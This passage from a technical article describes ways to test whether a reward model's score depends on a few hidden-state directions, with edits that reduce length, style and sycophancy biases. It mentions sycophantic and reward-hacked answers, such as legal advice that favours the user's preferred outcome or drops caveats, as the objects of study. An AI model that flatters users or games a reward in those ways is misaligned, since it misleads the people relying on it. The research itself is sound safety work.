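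The method was much less effective against sycophancy and preferences for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are entangled with quality and with each other, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias. The direction may also vary between prompts. Suppose sycophancy changes the hidden state for prompt $i$ by $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q}_i$, where $\mathbf{q}_i$ varies between prompts, is perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}$ and averages to zero. The difference in averages is then $\mathbf{p}$, and removing it leaves the effect $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{q}_i$ unchanged.

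*HARVE* did improve results in its sycophancy category for all eight models, by 13 points on average. That category consists of legal answers that favour the user's preferred outcome, replace advice with disclaimers or drop caveats. One language model wrote the hacked answers for both training and testing. The two results may therefore concern different kinds of sycophancy.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with *HARVE*'s, no longer uses the same edit everywhere. It prepares an edit for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence. For a new dataset, it ranks the edits by how strongly the original score varies with the attribute and how much the edit changes the scores. The ranking doesn't require knowing which responses people preferred. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five reward models.

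| Benchmark | Best-ranked edit | Several edits combined |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 6.0 | 6.9 |

For each attribute, they edit the head along $\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{h}, z)$, where $z$ is a learned measure of the attribute. If an edit removes $\mathbf{c}$ completely, the new weights $\mathbf{w}'$ satisfy

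$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{w}'^T\mathbf{h}, z) = \mathbf{w}'^T\mathbf{c} = 0,$$

so the score no longer correlates with the attribute on the texts used to compute $\mathbf{c}$. On other texts, the covariance may be different and the correlation can return. The edits also helped in practice. When Liu and colleagues used an edited RM-Mistral-7B to train language models, the resulting models were less wordy and less sycophantic, with responses of similar quality according to an AI judge.

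An edit can also act before the last layer. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses selected sparse-autoencoder features and improves accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. It finds that formatting-related features are concentrated in the early layers.

These experiments show that certain directions affect the score. An analyst needs different tests to show that a few directions are enough, meaning that the rest hardly matter. Before running those tests, the analyst must estimate the directions from enough texts.

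### How many gradients to sample

*Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* recommends

$$N = \alpha\,k\log(m)$$

gradients, where $m$ is the number of coordinates, $k$ is the number of eigenvalues to examine, and $\alpha$ is now a safety factor between 2 and 10. For $k = 10$ and $m = 4{,}096$, this gives about 170 to 830 gradients. The analyst should choose $k$ a little larger than the number of directions they hope to keep, since otherwise they can't see whether a gap follows.

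The rule is a heuristic based on a theorem that assumes independent samples and gradients no longer than some $L$. The theorem guarantees that the estimate of $\lambda_k$ is probably within a relative error $\varepsilon$ if

$$N \ge (\beta+1)\,\frac{4L^2\lambda_1}{\lambda_k^2\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log(m),$$

where each of the two possible errors, too high or too low, has a probability of at most $m^{-\beta}$. Suppose $L^2$ is four times $\lambda_1$, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and an error of 50% is acceptable. With $\beta = 1$, the theorem asks for about 106,000 gradients. This number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The rule of thumb relies on the function being better behaved than the theorem has to assume. Because of the independence condition, 830 token gradients from two responses wouldn't satisfy the rule.

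The paper also recommends a bootstrap to check the estimate. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the existing gradients, with replacement, recomputes the eigenvalues and the subspace, and repeats this at least 100 times. For a reward model, resampling whole prompts is safer. If the ranges of two neighbouring eigenvalues overlap, the gap between them may be due to chance. However, the bootstrap can't reveal a direction that matters only in texts outside the sample. Constantine and colleagues similarly warn about functions that vary only in a small part of their domain.

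### Step 1: predict the score from the kept directions

One can test a fixed subspace by projecting each hidden state onto the $k$ kept directions, fitting a flexible regression from these $k$ numbers to the score, and measuring how much of the score variance it explains on held-out prompts. The loss doesn't determine each prompt's overall score level, so the fairest target is the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, predicted as the difference between the fitted function's values for the two responses.

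A regression that explains little of the variance counts against the assumption, however large the spectral gap. In the sign-flip example, the gap is perfect and the regression explains nothing. A poor fit could also come from the regression itself. To check, the analyst can look for pairs of texts with almost the same $k$ numbers but very different scores, since no function of the kept directions can predict both scores well.

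A fixed subspace must predict the score well, but that is not enough, because a direction can predict the score merely by correlating with the features that determine it. In the earlier example of a reward model that ignores length, the direction $(1,2)$, computed from average differences, points mostly along length and still predicts 56% of the variance in the score.

### Step 2: exchange the discarded parts

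The second test changes the hidden state directly. Take two texts $A$ and $B$, with hidden states $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ at the last token of some layer. If $P$ now projects onto the kept directions, combine the kept part of one state with the discarded part of the other:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{mix}} = P\mathbf{h}_A + (I-P)\,\mathbf{h}_B.$$

Run the rest of the network on text $A$ with $\mathbf{h}_{\text{mix}}$ in place of $\mathbf{h}_A$. If only the kept directions matter, the score stays the same. Write $r(\mathbf{h})$ for the score with $\mathbf{h}$ inserted at that position, and compute

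$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(r(\mathbf{h}_{\text{mix}})-r(\mathbf{h}_A))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(r(\mathbf{h}_B)-r(\mathbf{h}_A))^2\big]}.$$

A value of 0 means the discarded part has no effect, and a value of 1 means exchanging it changes the score as much as exchanging the whole state. If exchanging the whole state hardly changes the score, the information probably reaches the end of the network through other positions, and the analyst should choose a later layer.

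The result needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size. Ten random directions out of 4,096 contain about 0.2% of a typical vector's squared length, so they preserve almost nothing of $\mathbf{h}_A$, and $\rho$ should be close to 1, which is easy to beat. The first ten principal components are a harder comparison because they preserve much more of the variation between texts. A $\rho$ far from 0 is evidence against the assumption, especially if it is no lower than in these comparisons.

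Steps 1 and 2 are closely related. If the kept and discarded parts are statistically independent, the exchange amounts to drawing a new discarded part while holding the kept part fixed, so $\rho$ is exactly 1 minus the largest share of variance that any function of the kept directions can explain. If the parts are dependent, the two tests can disagree. For the direction $(1,2)$, step 1 implies $\rho = 0.44$, but the exchange gives 0.80, because most of the direction's predictive power comes from a correlation in the texts.

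### When the exchange creates states that no text produces

The exchange can break dependencies between parts of the hidden state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that exchanging coordinates can produce states outside almost any region except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. It also tests three common ways of changing hidden states in real networks, and all three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

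This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes turns class B into class A. For one of the two class B inputs, however, this works only because the addition activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The experiment therefore seems to confirm the analyst's theory, even though the network doesn't normally use this mechanism.

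A false alarm is equally possible. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every real text, and the score is

$$x_1 + 5\max(0,\, |x_1-x_2|-1).$$

On real texts, the score is always $x_1$, so keeping $x_1$ is enough. But the exchange takes $x_1$ from one text and $x_2$ from another. If both values are standard normal, they differ by more than 1 in about 48% of exchanges, which makes the score jump. Step 2 would then reject a description that is correct for every real text.

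The analyst should therefore measure how far the mixed states lie from real ones and compare that with the distances between real states. Nadaf's library also labels each unusual state it flags as harmless if its effect on the score is small and pernicious if the effect is large. The analyst can't use that label to decide whether to trust step 2, because the effect would also be large if the discarded directions mattered.

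One remedy is to exchange parts only between texts whose kept coordinates are almost equal. Then $\mathbf{h}_{\text{mix}}$ is close to $\mathbf{h}_B$, which is a real state. But the test no longer separates correlated features, so it adds little to step 1. We would report results with and without this restriction. If only the unrestricted exchange changes the score, the cause could be either a discarded feature that matters or an unnatural state, and we would need real edits to tell which.

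Repeating the exchange on many different prompts also helps. In another constructed network, Grant and colleagues find that a change with no visible effect in one context changes the output in another. They also show that a training penalty can keep exchanged states closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate, but they note that this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

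### Step 3: compare groups of prompts

One can estimate a separate subspace for each group of prompts, such as coding, medical advice and creative writing, and measure the principal angles between these subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of $W_1$ and $W_2$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $W_1^TW_2$.

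All the angles are worth reporting. If one group uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and another uses $x_1$ and $x_3$, the angles between their subspaces are 0 and 90 degrees. The distance that Zou and Lewis use depends only on the largest angle, so it would not show that the groups share $x_1$.

Sampling error also produces angles between subspaces. Its size can be estimated by splitting each group's prompts in half and comparing the subspaces fitted to the two halves. If the angles between groups are clearly larger than those between halves, that is evidence against a single shared subspace. For comparison, even the smallest angle between two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is around 84 degrees.

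Angles don't reveal a sign flip, so the analyst should also fit the regression from step 1 on one group and use it to predict scores in another. In the sign-flip example, every prediction would have the wrong sign. The sample-size rule applies to each group separately, so fifty groups would require about 8,300 to 41,600 gradients.

### Step 4: use another source of texts

The next step is to estimate the subspace again on responses from a different source, such as another language model or a later stage of training, and compare the angles as in step 3. A second test is to use the directions and the regression from the first source to predict scores on the second source. The description is specific to the first source if the angles are much larger than the sampling error or the predictions get much worse.

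For $\frac{1}{2}x_1^2 + x_2$, the direction from the collection with little variation in $x_1$ passes steps 1 and 2 almost perfectly, but it is at 90 degrees to the direction from the more varied collection. Even when two sources agree, they may do so only because both lack the same kind of text, such as abusive language.

### Step 5: repeat the tests on null models

Running the same analysis on a network with random weights and on a reward model trained on shuffled preferences provides two null models for comparison. Both have a linear head, so they pass steps 1 and 2 perfectly at the last layer. At earlier layers, the reward model being tested should have a clearer gap, a better prediction or a smaller $\rho$ than the null models.

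If it doesn't, its score may still depend on only a few directions, but the claim that it learned this structure from human preferences fails. A third null model, the original language model with a random reward head, requires no training.

### Step 6: edit real texts

Finally, one can test the subspace by rewriting responses so that they differ in the property a direction is supposed to represent, then comparing the score change predicted from the kept coordinates with the actual change. It is just as important to test edits that shouldn't affect the score. If the score changes a lot while the kept coordinates stay the same, the subspace is missing something that affects the score.

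The length test by Fein and colleagues is a good example of how to make such an edit. They had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to an average of 477, while keeping the answers correct. A rewrite can easily change something else, so someone should check the pairs, as the law students did for RewardHackBench. The analyst should also remove all possible backups, such as a second refusal, at the same time.

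No published study seems to have applied all six steps to a reward model. The table applies them to the functions from earlier sections. Step 1 gives the share of variance that the kept directions explain, and step 2 gives $\rho$ for texts with different prompts. For the sine example, step 1 assumes a straight-line fit and two coordinates that vary independently and equally. The tanh function is the clearest example of a function that has a perfect spectral gap but fails step 1.

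| Function | Kept | Eigenvalues | Step 1 | Step 2 | Other steps that reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, with a sign that depends on the prompt | formality | 1, then 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 3 (predictions across groups), 6 |
| Fifty prompt types with one direction each | all fifty | fifty of 0.02, then 0 | 2% | 0.98 | 3 |
| $\tanh(5x_1) + 0.1x_2$, with $x_1 = \pm 1$ | $x_2$ | 0.01, then 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 6 |
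| Closeness to an ideal response 64 units away | the line to the ideal | 16,388, then 4 | 67% | 0.33 | 4 (texts near the ideal) |
| $x_1 + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with tokens at whole numbers | 81 degrees from $x_1$ | 40.5, then 0 | 2% | unreliable between tokens | 6 |
| Correctness, with longer correct responses | $(1,2)$, from average differences | not used | 56% | 0.80 | 4, 6 |
| $\frac{1}{2}x_1^2 + x_2$, with little variation in $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 1, then 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 4 |
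| $x_1$ with a penalty for rare abuse | $x_1$ | 1, then 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 4, 6 (if the texts include abuse) |
| Last layer of any network with a linear head | $\mathbf{w}$ | $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$, then 0 | 100% | 0 | 5 |
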